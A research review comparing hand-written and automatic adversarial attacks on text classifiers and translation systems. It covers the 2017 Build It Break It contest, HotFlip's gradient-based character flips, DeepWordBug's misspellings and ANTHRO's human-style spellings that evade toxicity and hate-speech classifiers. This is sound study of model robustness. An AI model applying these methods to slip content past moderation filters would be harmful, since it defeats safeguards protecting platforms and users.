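# Human-written breaks compared with early automatic adversarial text attacks

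## What counts as breaking a language system

Adversarial testing of language systems means looking for text that a model gets wrong but a person would easily get right. Since about 2017, researchers have done this in two ways. Some ask people to write or edit sentences by hand. Others build an automatic attack, a program that keeps altering a text and checking the model's response until the model errs or it has no more changes to try. The number of failures found by each method is hard to compare because the counts often measure different things.

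The simplest system to try this on is a text classifier, a model that gives each text one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier for film reviews has two labels, positive and negative. It should label "I love this movie!" positive. If the sentence is changed to "I'm mad for this movie!", the review is just as favorable, but a crude classifier that associates "mad" with bad reviews may label it negative. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses this pair to explain the rules of a contest in breaking language systems. The edit is label-preserving, meaning that the correct label stays the same, so the model's label should too.

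A different edit gives "I wanted to love this movie, and I couldn't." This edit is label-changing because the correct answer is now negative. A classifier that relies on the word "love" will still answer positive, which is now wrong. Both altered sentences are breaks. A break is an input with a clear correct answer that a model gets wrong, found by someone or something trying to make the model err. The model under attack is called the target model. An original and its altered version form a minimal pair if they differ in one small and deliberate way.

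*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) formally defines the two kinds of break. A text altered within the attack's rules is a "fickle" example if the model's answer changes but the true answer doesn't, and an "obstinate" example if the true answer changes but the model's answer doesn't. In one obstinate example, a version of BERT, a 2018 language model that many of these studies attack, had to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. It correctly matched a question about the difference between analog and digital systems with a reworded version. After "difference" was changed to "sameness" in one of the two, the model still called them duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

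A model that does better against the usual automatic attacks may have become less responsive to real changes in meaning. Chen and colleagues trained BERT to withstand synonym swaps on a task where it judges whether one sentence follows from another. The success rate of a synonym attack fell from 36% to 11%, but the success rate of an attack that swaps in a single antonym rose from 56% to 63%.

Programs are also less able than people to make edits that change the label. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, wrote such edits by hand, without targeting a model. They turned one negative film review positive with changes that included making a "promising" premise "perfect" and "copious" gags "hilarious". They argued that a program that could change a text's label would usually already have to be able to do the task. The antonym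 swaps are a partial counterexample, since they suit tasks where reversing one word usually changes the answer. Chen and colleagues conceded that even in those tasks it sometimes doesn't. For example, replacing "great" weather with "bad" doesn't change the answer if the conclusion rests on the other half of the sentence. Most automatic attacks therefore use only edits meant to preserve the label, on the assumption that they do.

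### Why the image definition does not carry over

That assumption comes from image recognition, where it is a safe one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change r that would produce a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel of x + r kept inside the normal range. The changes they found were so small that people could hardly see them. They were also nothing like random damage. Handwritten digits under random noise so heavy that a person could barely read them still got the right label about half the time, whereas the networks misclassified every digit that carried the much smaller, optimised change.

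Human judges weren't needed to confirm that the altered pictures still showed the same thing, because the changes were too small to see. One of the networks labelled a whole column of the pictures "ostrich", but changes that small can't turn a photograph of something else into a photograph of an ostrich. Keeping the change small therefore ensured that the correct label stayed the same, and the size of the change also gave the attack a quantity to minimise.

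Readers can see every edit to a text, which is why Alzantot and Sharma (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, concluded that the approach used for images does not transfer to text. It is also unclear what counts as a small edit to a text, and the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) lists this first among the problems of moving to text. Changing one word can reverse the advice, as in "Nobody should miss this film" and "Everybody should miss this film", while a good paraphrase may replace nearly every word without changing the verdict.

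An attack can also make a pixel very slightly brighter, but it can't change a word by such a small amount, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "great". A model turns words into lists of numbers, and an attack could nudge those. However, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that the nudged numbers generally don't correspond to any word, so a text attack has to pick from actual replacements.

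Instead of requiring that an edit be invisible, researchers usually require that it preserve meaning. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), which deals with systems such as machine translation, states that the edit should keep the meaning of the input and destroy the meaning of the output. This is sensible, but someone has to judge meaning, and most edits to a sentence change it. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) gave this tendency to change meaning as their reason for not paraphrasing. They kept the original paragraph and added a sentence to the end. To a passage naming John Elway as the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, they added that Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a system that had answered "John Elway"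 now answered "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen systems, the average score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100.

### What an attacker can see and change

A white-box attack uses the inside of the target model, especially its gradients, which show how the model's error would change if each input value moved slightly. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, and each request for a prediction is called a query. Some black-box attackers see only the label, while others also see the model's confidence, which helps a lot. If a swap takes the model from 99% positive to 80% positive, the attacker knows the swap helped even though the label hasn't changed. A person typing sentences into a web page is also a black-box attacker, and seeing the confidence helps them in the same way.

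The search space is the set of all altered texts that an attack's rules allow it to produce. For word swaps, *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives its size as (T + 1)^W − 1, where W is the number of words in the text and T is the number of possible substitutes for each word. A 20-word review with ten substitutes per word has about 6.7 × 10²⁰ altered versions, so no program tries them all. A greedy search instead tests each one-word swap, keeps the one that most lowers the model's confidence in the right answer, and repeats.

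An attack's success rate depends heavily on which substitutions it is allowed to make. Yoo and colleagues ran the same greedy search against the same BERT classifier on the same short film reviews, using three sources of substitutes, each with its own similarity filters. The attack succeeded on 20.6%, 59.4% and 78.6% of the reviews. With the most restrictive source, the rate ranged only from 17.0% to 21.8% across ten search methods. The method mattered more with the most permissive source, where the rate ranged from 48.8% to 82.4%. Even so, when a new attack has a high success rate, readers should first check whether its rules on substitutions were loosened.

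An attack can fail for two reasons. It may abandon a path or run out of queries before finding a text in its search space that would break the model, which a better search or a larger query budget can fix. Or the text that would break the model may lie outside the search space. For example, "I'm mad for this movie!" has one more word than "I love this movie!", so a program that only swaps one word for another can't produce it, however long it runs. Free writing, which is human adversarial writing without a rule that limits edits to single characters or words, doesn't have this restriction.

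### Raw success and valid success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the target model makes an error, measured before anyone checks the altered text. It is easy to compute, but a program can raise it by damaging the text. One attack examined in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) changed a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy", and the classifier's label switched from positive to negative. This counts as a success for the attack, though many readers would agree with the classifier that the altered review is negative.

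An altered text is a valid example if human readers confirm its intended label. Studies often add further conditions, and the choice affects which texts count. For example, one attack turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick", which is still negative about the film but is ungrammatical. Morris and colleagues sort such conditions into meaning, grammar, character overlap and whether the text avoids suspicion. They also point out that preserving meaning doesn't always preserve the label. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but changes the right answer if the task is to tell modern from early modern English.

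Counting only the altered texts that readers accept can change which attacker does better. In an invented example, a program attacks 100 reviews and the model errs on 90, but readers accept only 30 of those 90 altered texts. A writer attacks the same reviews and fools the model on 40, and readers accept 32 of those.

| | Program | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews attacked | 100 | 100 |
| Model errs | 90 | 40 |
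| Readers accept the altered text | 30 | 32 |
| Attack success rate | 90% | 40% |
| Share of successes accepted | 33% | 80% |
| Valid rate | 30% | 32% |

The valid rate is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of successes that readers accept, which gives 0.90 × 0.33 ≈ 0.30 for the program and 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32 for the writer. The program's raw success rate is more than twice the writer's, but their valid rates are effectively level, since a gap of two in a hundred could easily be luck. The program's search space may also have held more than 30 valid breaks, because a typical attack stops at the first text that makes the model err. If readers reject that text, a better one may have been a few swaps further on.

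Readers also make mistakes, so the check needs a baseline on unaltered text. Jia and Liang tested crowd workers, who scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 79.5 on the altered ones. Most of that drop occurred because the attack picked the worst result from up to five versions of each question, which gave people up to five chances to make a mistake. With one randomly chosen version, the human score was 89.2.

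The gap between raw and checked success persists in systems newer than the classifiers of that period. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines attempts to get harmful answers out of chat models. In one of its comparisons, the attack that ranked first under an automatic judge came last after a correction for the judge's false positives.

### When a comparison is fair

A comparison between human writers and a program means little unless both attacked the same inputs and the same target model. Writers who can choose which reviews to work on will choose the easy ones, and a long review gives a program more words to swap. Success rates also depend on the target model. In the tests by Yoo and colleagues, the greedy search with the most restrictive substitutes succeeded on 20.6% of film reviews against BERT and on 38.4% against an LSTM, an older type of network.

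Matching the permitted edits is more awkward because it changes what the comparison measures. Restricting people to one-for-one word swaps shows whether they or the program search that set of edits better, but it forbids most of what a writer would naturally do. Letting people write freely reveals failures that the program's rules exclude, but a writer's success is then little evidence of how well the program searches. Both kinds of trial are worth running as long as nobody uses the result of one to answer the other's question.

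The validity check also has to be the same for human-written and automatic attacks, with the same question put to readers who wrote none of the texts and preferably don't know where each came from. The wording of the question matters because, as Morris and colleagues warn, people asked whether two sentences are "similar" may say yes just because few words differ. They ask instead whether the changes preserve the meaning. It also helps to know how much human work went into the "automatic" attacks. Jia and Liang's main attack generated its distracting sentences by rule, but crowd workers then fixed the grammar and removed the sentences that didn't fit.

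The last criterion is the budget of time or queries. A small budget can make a model look more robust than it is. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), a defence appeared to cut attack success much more under a light search than under a heavier one. Programs can easily be compared on equal budgets. The tests in *LBA* (2026) held five attacks to the same tight query limit before ten volunteers labelled the altered film reviews. It is harder to match budgets between programs and people, since nobody can ask a volunteer to try thousands of versions of one review. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) gave both sides the same reviews, target model and word-swap rule, but still warns that comparing success rates across such different numbers of queries may mislead. There is no obvious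 way to convert a writer's time into a program's queries, so a study has to state both.

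## The 2017 contest between human and automatic breakers

The 2017 contest Build It Break It, The Language Edition, organised by Ettinger and colleagues, tested hand-written and automatic attacks on the same systems. Builders supplied classifiers that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and four teams of breakers tried to make them fail. Teams from Utrecht University and Ohio State University wrote their attacks by hand. A team from the University of Melbourne and VTeX, a company in Vilnius, generated theirs with programs and selected from the output. The two hand-writing teams scored clearly higher, but the teams differed in the edits they made and in their access to the systems, so the scores alone can't show why.

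All four teams drew on the same pool of about 500 review sentences. Each team chose sentences, edited each one slightly, and submitted the original and the edit as a minimal pair. The edit could preserve or change the correct label. A pair broke a system if the system labelled only one of the two sentences correctly. Ettinger and colleagues chose this rule because the small difference between the sentences should then explain the failure.

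Breakers in the contest could not query the target systems. According to the contest's web page, *Build It, Break It*, they saw the systems' predictions on a separate set of sentences and then had a week to finish their pairs. The builders ran their systems on the pairs afterwards. People can write pairs without querying a classifier by guessing what will confuse it, but an automatic attack relies on the classifier's responses to guide its search. The Melbourne team had also entered the contest as a builder, so it trained its attack on one of its own classifiers.

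The six target systems all predate BERT. Two were convolutional neural networks (CNNs) from Melbourne, one trained on whole sentences and the other on phrases. CNNs look for short runs of words that signal a label. The organisers added three more systems. The sixth, from *Strawman* (Cho, 2017), was a deliberately naive classifier based on single words and pairs of adjacent words. This classifier had the best average F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, across all the breakers' sentences, but it scored only 0.528, and guessing between two labels would give about 0.5.

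### How the teams made their pairs

The Ohio State team wrote 99 pairs. *Breaking NLP* (Mahler, Cheung and colleagues, 2017) sorts the edits into changes of grammar, word meaning, implication and world knowledge. For example, the team made "As pretty and light as a feather on the wind" negative by replacing the feather with a brick, and five of the six systems mislabelled the new version. Five also mislabelled "I think it's a film", which the team turned into faint praise by deleting "sweet". Two other pairs, in which the team put sarcastic quotation marks around a word of praise, broke all six systems.

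The Utrecht team, Staliūnaitė and Bonfil (2017), worked in much the same way. In *Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*, they report the most errors on words such as "hardly" and "supposedly", which convey the reviewer's opinion without being positive or negative themselves. They also added the grade "A+" to a review that called a film "vaguely noir-ish nonsense". Every system still labelled it incorrectly, and the team suspects that the systems filter out such characters before classifying.

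The Melbourne team started from the image attacks of Szegedy and colleagues. Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2017), in *BIBI System Description*, write the goal as

minimise L(h(x), 1 − l) + α · distance(h(x), x),

where x is the original sentence, h(x) is the altered one and l is the correct label, written as 0 or 1, so that 1 − l is the wrong label. L is the loss, which measures how far the classifier's answer is from a given label. A small loss on the wrong label means that the classifier is confidently wrong. The second term penalises large changes, and α sets the size of the penalty. Li and colleagues first tried to solve this directly with simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. The sentences it produced could be nonsense to a human reader, so they split the task into two stages.

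The first stage found the words that mattered most to the classifier, Melbourne's sentence-level CNN. Li and colleagues attacked it as a black box using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. The program took a random sentence and decided word by word whether to keep or remove each one. It repeated this for up to 100 rounds. Its reward was the resulting change in the CNN's loss, minus a penalty for each word removed, so it scored best by removing only the few words that the CNN's answer depended on.

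In the second stage, the program replaced those words instead of deleting them. It looked up synonyms with the same part of speech in WordNet, a large database of English words, and checked whether each one pushed the network towards the wrong label. The team also tried label-changing edits, using antonyms that the network might not recognise.

The team then discarded every pair for which the loss changed by less than 1. Under the usual definition of this loss, a rise of 1 cuts the probability of the correct label to about 37% of its previous value, for example from 95% to 35%. Li and colleagues expected that smaller changes might fool their own network but not others. Finally, they removed garbled sentences and those with a wrong or unclear label by hand, such as "I don't like this lovely movie", and corrected small grammatical errors.

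Li and colleagues were left with only 42 pairs from a pool they put at 521 sentences. They wrote that they could not call the automatic approach a success because it didn't work on all the sentences. The teams that wrote pairs by hand also found the task difficult. Mahler and colleagues had trouble reaching 100 pairs because many of their ideas needed a particular construction that few sentences in the pool contained.

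VTeX's program never checked whether a classifier had made an error, so it wasn't an automatic attack in the usual sense, and its low score is little evidence about programs that do check. According to the description that Ettinger and colleagues reproduce, the company trained a sequence-to-sequence network, the type then common in machine translation, to copy sentences from film reviews. It then made three versions by training the network further on all the contest's training sentences, only the positive ones, or only the negative ones. VTeX hoped that the positive version would copy a sentence with more positive wording, and the negative version with more negative wording. Half of the outputs contained markers for unknown words, and many of the others were identical to the input. About 150 changed sentences remained, and the team picked 100 by hand.

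The teams writing by hand could also choose from a wider range of edits than Melbourne's program. Its rules did not allow replacing "feather" with "brick", a one-word change, because the words are neither synonyms nor antonyms. Nor did they allow adding sarcastic quotation marks or a grade. Some successful human edits were simpler. In another review, Ohio State changed "convincing" to "unconvincing", which an antonym swap could also have done, and four of the six systems mislabelled the result.

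Ettinger and colleagues found that some hand-written pairs were hardly minimal because the breakers had changed the sentence significantly. For example, Ohio State turned a five-word review praising a science fiction film into a 17-word sentence in which the reviewer can't see why other people praise it. The researchers recommended a clearer definition of a minimal pair and an outside check.

### The scores

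Ettinger and colleagues give the formula for a team's score as

score = (1/N) · Σ aᵢbᵢ,

where N is the number of systems, aᵢ is the accuracy of system i on a separate set of development sentences, and bᵢ is the percentage of the team's examples that break it. Suppose there are two systems with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70, and a team breaks them on 30% and 40% of its examples. The products are 24 and 28, so the team scores 26. The weighting gives more credit for breaking a strong system than for breaking a weak one.

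| Team | Method | Pairs | Score | Pairs that broke the sentence-level CNN | Pairs that broke the other five systems, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | Written by hand | 49 | 31.17 | 80% | 73% |
| Ohio State | Written by hand | 99 | 28.66 | 79% | 71% |
| Melbourne | Reinforcement learning and substitution, with human filtering | 42 | 19.28 | 79% | 46% |
| VTeX | Sequence-to-sequence generation, with hand-picked output | 97 | 7.48 | 14% | 19% |

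The percentages in the table are twice those that the organisers published, because the organisers appear to have divided the number of broken pairs by the number of sentences. Mahler and colleagues report that Ohio State's pairs broke the systems 72.6% of the time on average, while the published figures for the same pairs average 36.3%. Cho's paper supports this reading, since he equates a difference of about one percentage point with six cases, which fits a total of 574 sentences, or 287 pairs. The published figures also imply the pair counts for Utrecht and VTeX. The halving doesn't affect the ranking, but it makes the attacks look weaker than they were.

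The published scores also don't seem to use the weights in the formula. They fit a different weight described by Li and colleagues, the F1 of the systems on the original sentences that each team chose to edit. This helped Utrecht, whose originals were easier for the systems (an average F1 of 0.84) than Ohio State's (0.79) or Melbourne's (0.75). With a weight of 0.80 for every team, the scores would be about 29.8 for Utrecht, 29.0 for Ohio State, 20.5 for Melbourne and 7.3 for VTeX. The order would stay the same, but Utrecht's lead over Ohio State would nearly disappear.

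### The network that Melbourne could query

Melbourne did as well as the hand-writing teams against only one system, the sentence-level CNN, which was the network it had trained its attack on. Li and colleagues confirm this in their paper, calling the network an "imaginary enemy". The program could test each candidate on the network, and the team kept only pairs that had substantially changed the network's loss. Even so, nine of the 42 pairs didn't break it. Li and colleagues don't explain why, but a sentence that the network already mislabelled could pass the loss filter without producing a break.

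The attack was much less effective on systems that the program hadn't queried. Its pairs broke the other five systems at rates between 40% and 55%. Even Melbourne's phrase-level CNN, which had the same design but different training data, broke on only 19 of the 42 pairs, compared with 33 for the sentence-level network. The teams that wrote pairs by hand couldn't query any of the systems, but their pairs broke each one at a rate between 67% and 80%.

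The hand-written pairs therefore worked on more of the systems than pairs tuned to a single network. But the contest didn't test how well Melbourne's program would do with access to all six systems. Automatic attacks rely on querying the target, and this program matched the human writers on the only system it could query. It might have matched them on the others too, although the team would still have had to discard most of its output.

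### What a broken pair shows

The contest's definition of a break makes the rates hard to interpret. A pair counted as broken even if the system mislabelled the original and got the edit right. A system that flips a coin for every sentence would get both sentences right in a quarter of the pairs and both wrong in another quarter, so the other half would count as broken even though the edits had no effect on it. The rate would also be 50% for a system that guessed on only one sentence of each pair.

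Ordinary mistakes also produce breaks. A system that labels three-quarters of sentences correctly would break on 37.5% of pairs made of two unrelated sentences (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). Melbourne's average of 46% on the five systems it couldn't query isn't clearly better than that, because with 42 pairs, luck alone could easily move the result by 15 percentage points in either direction. Weighting by accuracy reduces the reward for breaking a system that is weak overall, but it doesn't correct for a good system that guesses on a few confusing sentences.

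The break rates of the teams that wrote their edits by hand are too high for guessing to explain, but they depend heavily on the kind of edit. If an edit changes the correct label, a system that gives both sentences the same answer gets one of them wrong, and the pair counts as broken. If the edit preserves the label, giving the same answer never produces a break. Ohio State's edits changed the label in 87 of its 99 pairs, so a classifier that calls everything positive would have broken on 88% of them. The team's high rate therefore mainly shows that the systems often kept their answer when the meaning had changed. This is a real failure, but most automatic attacks test for a different one.

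Ohio State had little success with edits that preserved the label. None of its 12 such pairs broke more than half of the systems. Mahler and colleagues think the edits left enough of the original wording for the systems to reach the right answer anyway. Li and colleagues don't say how many of Melbourne's pairs changed the label, so nobody can tell from the scores whether people were better than the program at the same kind of edit.

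The direction of a break matters too, because an attack is supposed to make a sentence harder. Mahler and colleagues intended almost all of their edits to do so, and every system's F1 was much lower on their edited sentences than on the originals. The seven sample pairs that Ettinger and colleagues print give some idea of the other teams' breaks. The four hand-written pairs produced 16 breaks, and in 3 of them the system mislabelled the original and got the edit right. The three automatic pairs produced 9 breaks, and in 5 of them the system got only the edit right. The organisers chose these pairs for their interest, so the proportions may not hold for the full set.

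One of Ohio State's original sentences described a film as "a little too willing to swoon in its own weird embrace". The team changed "a little too willing" to "just willing enough" and labelled the new version positive, but all six systems labelled both versions negative. Ettinger and colleagues concluded that the systems couldn't recognise how "just" and "enough" turn a criticism into approval, though they wanted more pairs with the same construction before trusting the result. Their explanation is especially plausible for Cho's classifier, which processes at most two adjacent words at a time. Cho had warned that it would fail on longer expressions whose meaning didn't follow from their parts.

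One of Melbourne's pairs reordered the words of a review, which changed the correct label from positive to negative. The pair broke four systems. The phrase-level CNN labeled only the original correctly, while the other three labeled only the edited version correctly. The remaining two systems got both sentences wrong. Ettinger and colleagues found it hard to identify the cause because the edit had changed too much at once. The method that Li and colleagues describe has no step that reorders words, so it isn't clear how much of this edit came from the program.

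### Labels and human help

The contest scored systems against labels that the breakers supplied. The organisers also collected labels from crowd workers so that teams could check for large disagreements, but didn't use these in the scoring. Ettinger and colleagues reviewed the breakers' labels and found some questionable. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil gave a similar warning about their own pairs, since some sentences had more than one plausible reading.

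A single doubtful label can reverse the result for a pair. If a system labels each sentence positive or negative, changing the correct label of one sentence turns a break into a non-break, or the reverse. The "just willing enough" review still calls the film bizarre and sometimes repulsive, so a reader could reasonably label it negative. In that case all six systems were right about both sentences, and the pair broke none of them instead of all six. Doubtful labels could also count against the breakers. Ohio State added "not" to "This is one of the worst movies of the year" and labelled the result negative, and the pair broke no system. A reader who takes the new sentence as mild praise would count as many as six breaks.

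Ettinger and colleagues recommended that future contests check disputed labels independently. A later contest on fact-checking systems went further by multiplying the share of a team's claims that passed a manual check by the error rate the team caused, according to *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019). The 2017 contest also had no test of whether the edited sentences sounded natural. Mahler and colleagues tried to make theirs resemble real reviews but could not measure how well they had succeeded. They noted that unnatural sentences probably make it easier to break systems.

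Both teams with automatic entries chose by hand which outputs to submit, and the Melbourne team also corrected some. The contest therefore didn't measure what either program could do alone, but the programs scored lower even after people had removed their worst sentences. *DeSePtion* (2020) reports that one team in the later fact-checking contest also selected outputs by hand, removing clumsy claims generated by a model based on GPT-2, an early text generator.

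The contest also had only two teams on each side, so any difference in results could come from the teams' skill rather than their methods. Each team chose its own sentences from the pool, so the teams that wrote breaks by hand may have picked sentences that suited their ideas, while Melbourne kept whatever passed its filters.

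## Character flips and misspellings, 2017–2018

The Melbourne team's program in the 2017 contest replaced whole words, and people then had to remove the sentences it had garbled. Changing single letters seemed to avoid this problem. A reader can still recognize the word "oBposition" in a news story, but a classifier may not. In late 2017 and early 2018, researchers published two attacks based on this difference, and another team tested translation systems on misspellings that people really make. People and programs made different errors, and training a model on one kind gave it little protection against the other.

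### How HotFlip chooses a letter

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that reads text letter by letter and sorts news stories into four topics. One story described "a mood of optimism" in Soweto, a South African township. The classifier labelled it world news with 57% confidence, but after HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier labelled it science and technology with 95% confidence.

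HotFlip is a white-box attack, so it can use the classifier's gradients. The classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character present is 1 and the others are 0, so replacing "a" with "b" changes the entry for "a" from 1 to 0 and the entry for "b" from 0 to 1.

HotFlip combines the gradients of the loss J for these two entries, x(a) and x(b), to estimate the effect of a flip:

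change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a).

The second term has a minus sign because the entry for a goes down. The estimate is first-order, meaning it treats the loss as a straight line. It can be wrong because the real loss is curved and a flip is a full step from 0 to 1. HotFlip calculates the estimate for every position and every possible replacement, then picks the flip with the largest value.

Here are three possible flips in the word "mood", with invented gradients:

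| Flip | Result | Gradient for the new letter | Gradient for the old letter | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m → f | food | 1.0 | −0.7 | 1.7 |
| d → P | mooP | 1.1 | −0.4 | 1.5 |
| o → x | moxd | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The first flip has the highest estimate, but it produces "food", a real word. Ebrahimi and colleagues ruled out flips that produce a word in the vocabulary, because these are more likely to change the meaning. HotFlip would therefore choose "mooP". Under the usual definition of the loss, a rise of 1.5 would cut the probability of the correct label from 57% to about 13%.

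Testing every flip in a 200-character story with a 70-character alphabet would take 13,800 queries. With the estimate, HotFlip needs only one forward run of the classifier to get the loss and one backward run to get the gradient. It can also insert and delete letters, which it treats as a series of flips because the rest of the word shifts by one place.

One flip is often not enough, so HotFlip uses beam search rather than greedy search to combine flips, keeping several altered versions of the text at each step (ten in the main experiment). It calculates new gradients for each version, adds the estimate for the next flip to the total for the flips already made, and keeps the versions with the highest totals. This way, a flip that looks second-best at first can still be part of the best combination.

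### What HotFlip achieved

HotFlip changed up to 10% of the characters in a story and made the classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the stories. When 50% confidence was enough, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a 200-character story. Breaks that need only one letter, like "mooP", are therefore not typical.

Ebrahimi and colleagues then trained the classifier on flipped text. The success rate of an attack that used only flips fell from 98.16% to 69.32%. Training on letter changes found without gradients lowered it only to 95.63%.

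They also asked crowd workers to sort 600 stories by topic. The classifier had labelled all of the original stories correctly, but it mislabelled the half that HotFlip had altered. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered stories and 85.71% on the altered ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that the flips rarely change the meaning of a sentence. The study is good evidence that the labels stayed correct but weaker evidence that the meaning did, because the workers only had to name the topic, which a reader can usually tell from the rest of the story even if one word is unreadable.

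HotFlip can also swap whole words if the one-hot vector has an entry for each word instead of each character. Since word swaps change the meaning more easily than character swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the two words to have the same part of speech and similar word vectors (a cosine similarity above 0.8). The program also couldn't replace very common words such as "the", or swap a word for another form of itself.

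On film reviews, this version found only 41 breaks with one or two swaps, or 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) reported a slightly lower yield of about 1.6% in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*. Not all of these breaks were good English, and one changed "exudes none of the charm" to "infuses none of the charm". The strict constraints kept the yield low, and the synonym attacks of 2018 and 2019 searched much larger sets of words.

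### An attack without gradients

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepWordBug, a program that needs only the classifier's output scores. It first ranks the words by importance, for example by replacing each word with a marker for an unknown word and measuring how much the score changes. It then misspells the most important words by swapping two neighbouring letters, or by replacing, deleting or inserting a letter.

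Misspellings are very effective against classifiers that process whole words, because these classifiers have a fixed dictionary and treat every word outside it as the same unknown word. For example, they process "herat" like any other unknown string, with no connection to "heart".

With a limit of 30 edits per text, DeepWordBug's best ranking methods reduced accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value on a word-based network and 48% on a letter-based one. Misspelling randomly chosen words reduced it by only 7% and 11%. But the program kept editing until it reached the limit, and the news stories in the test averaged only about 41 words, so it could misspell about three-quarters of a story.

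### Human errors in machine translation

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) compared errors made by programs with errors made by people. They added errors to French, German and Czech sentences without querying the systems that would translate them into English, whereas HotFlip searches for the most damaging misspellings.

Belinkov and Bisk's programs made synthetic errors by swapping two letters in a word, shuffling all but the first and last letters, shuffling the whole word, or replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. The natural errors came from Wikipedia edit histories and from texts by language learners. Belinkov and Bisk built lists of these misspellings and replaced every word that had a listed misspelling. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) calls such errors "hybrid", because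 people made them but a program inserted them.

Belinkov and Bisk measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. The table gives the results for one network translating from German, after training on clean text or on text with errors.

| Training text | Clean test | Swapped letters | Keyboard typos | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
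| Swapped letters | 32.66 | 34.76 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
| Keyboard typos | 32.87 | 10.13 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Human errors | 25.79 | 8.20 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Shuffled words, keyboard typos and human errors | 31.29 | 30.93 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Every type of error badly damaged the translations of the network trained on clean text. Human errors seem to have done less harm than keyboard typos, but there were also fewer of them. The keyboard program changed a letter in every word, while the lists of human errors covered only 40% of the words in the German test.

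Training on one kind of error didn't protect against the other. The network trained on keyboard typos scored 13.88 on human errors, no better than the network trained on clean text. The network trained on human errors did slightly worse on keyboard typos than the one trained on clean text. Only training on a mixture gave good results on every test.

The high score for training on human errors may overstate the protection, because the training and test errors came from the same lists. The German list covered only 1,344 words, with an average of 2.5 misspellings each, so the network could have memorized many of the misspellings.

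Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German human errors to see why they differed from the synthetic ones. About a third reflected pronunciation, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and another third were missing letters, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". The four programs that generated the synthetic errors imitated neither kind. HotFlip and DeepWordBug could have produced both examples, since each example requires replacing or deleting only one letter. Many human misspellings were therefore within these attacks' search spaces, but an attack that selects edits only for the damage they cause will not favor the errors people make.

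A wider mix of synthetic errors gave better protection. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), training on a mix that included inserted letters recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to human errors. However, this training made no significant difference on MTNT, a separate test built from noisy online comments.

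### Misspellings that people write online

Many misspellings online are deliberate. People write "mor0ns" or "de-pres-sion", sometimes to get past a filter, and "democRATs" to make a point. In *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues collected more than 600,000 such variants from about 18 million sentences, many of them abusive. Their program, ANTHRO, groups spellings that sound alike and selects those within a few characters of the original word.

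Le and colleagues compared ANTHRO's variants with those of automatic attacks, including TextBugger, a 2018 attack meant to imitate typing errors. They generated variants of over 3,000 offensive words and searched 34 million news comments for matches. The comments contained 7.1% of TextBugger's variants and 55.7% of ANTHRO's. They also searched Reddit for variants of five common insults and found 51.6% of TextBugger's and 82.4% of ANTHRO's. ANTHRO had an advantage because people had already written all of its variants somewhere, but the result shows that many of these spellings recur.

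DeepWordBug did far worse, with none of its 31 variants found on Reddit. But Le and colleagues describe it as replacing letters with look-alike characters, while Gao and colleagues describe ordinary swaps, replacements, deletions and insertions. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether those simpler edits appear on Reddit.

ANTHRO is also an attack. It finds the words that matter most to a classifier and replaces each with the human-written variant that most reduces its confidence in the correct label. People supplied the spellings, but a program chose where to use them. Le and colleagues tested it on classifiers for toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying, built on BERT and on RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. These are the average attack success rates across the three tasks:

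| Source of misspellings | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger's rules | 83% | 79% |
| Human-written variants | 75% | 85% |
| Both | 89% | 92% |

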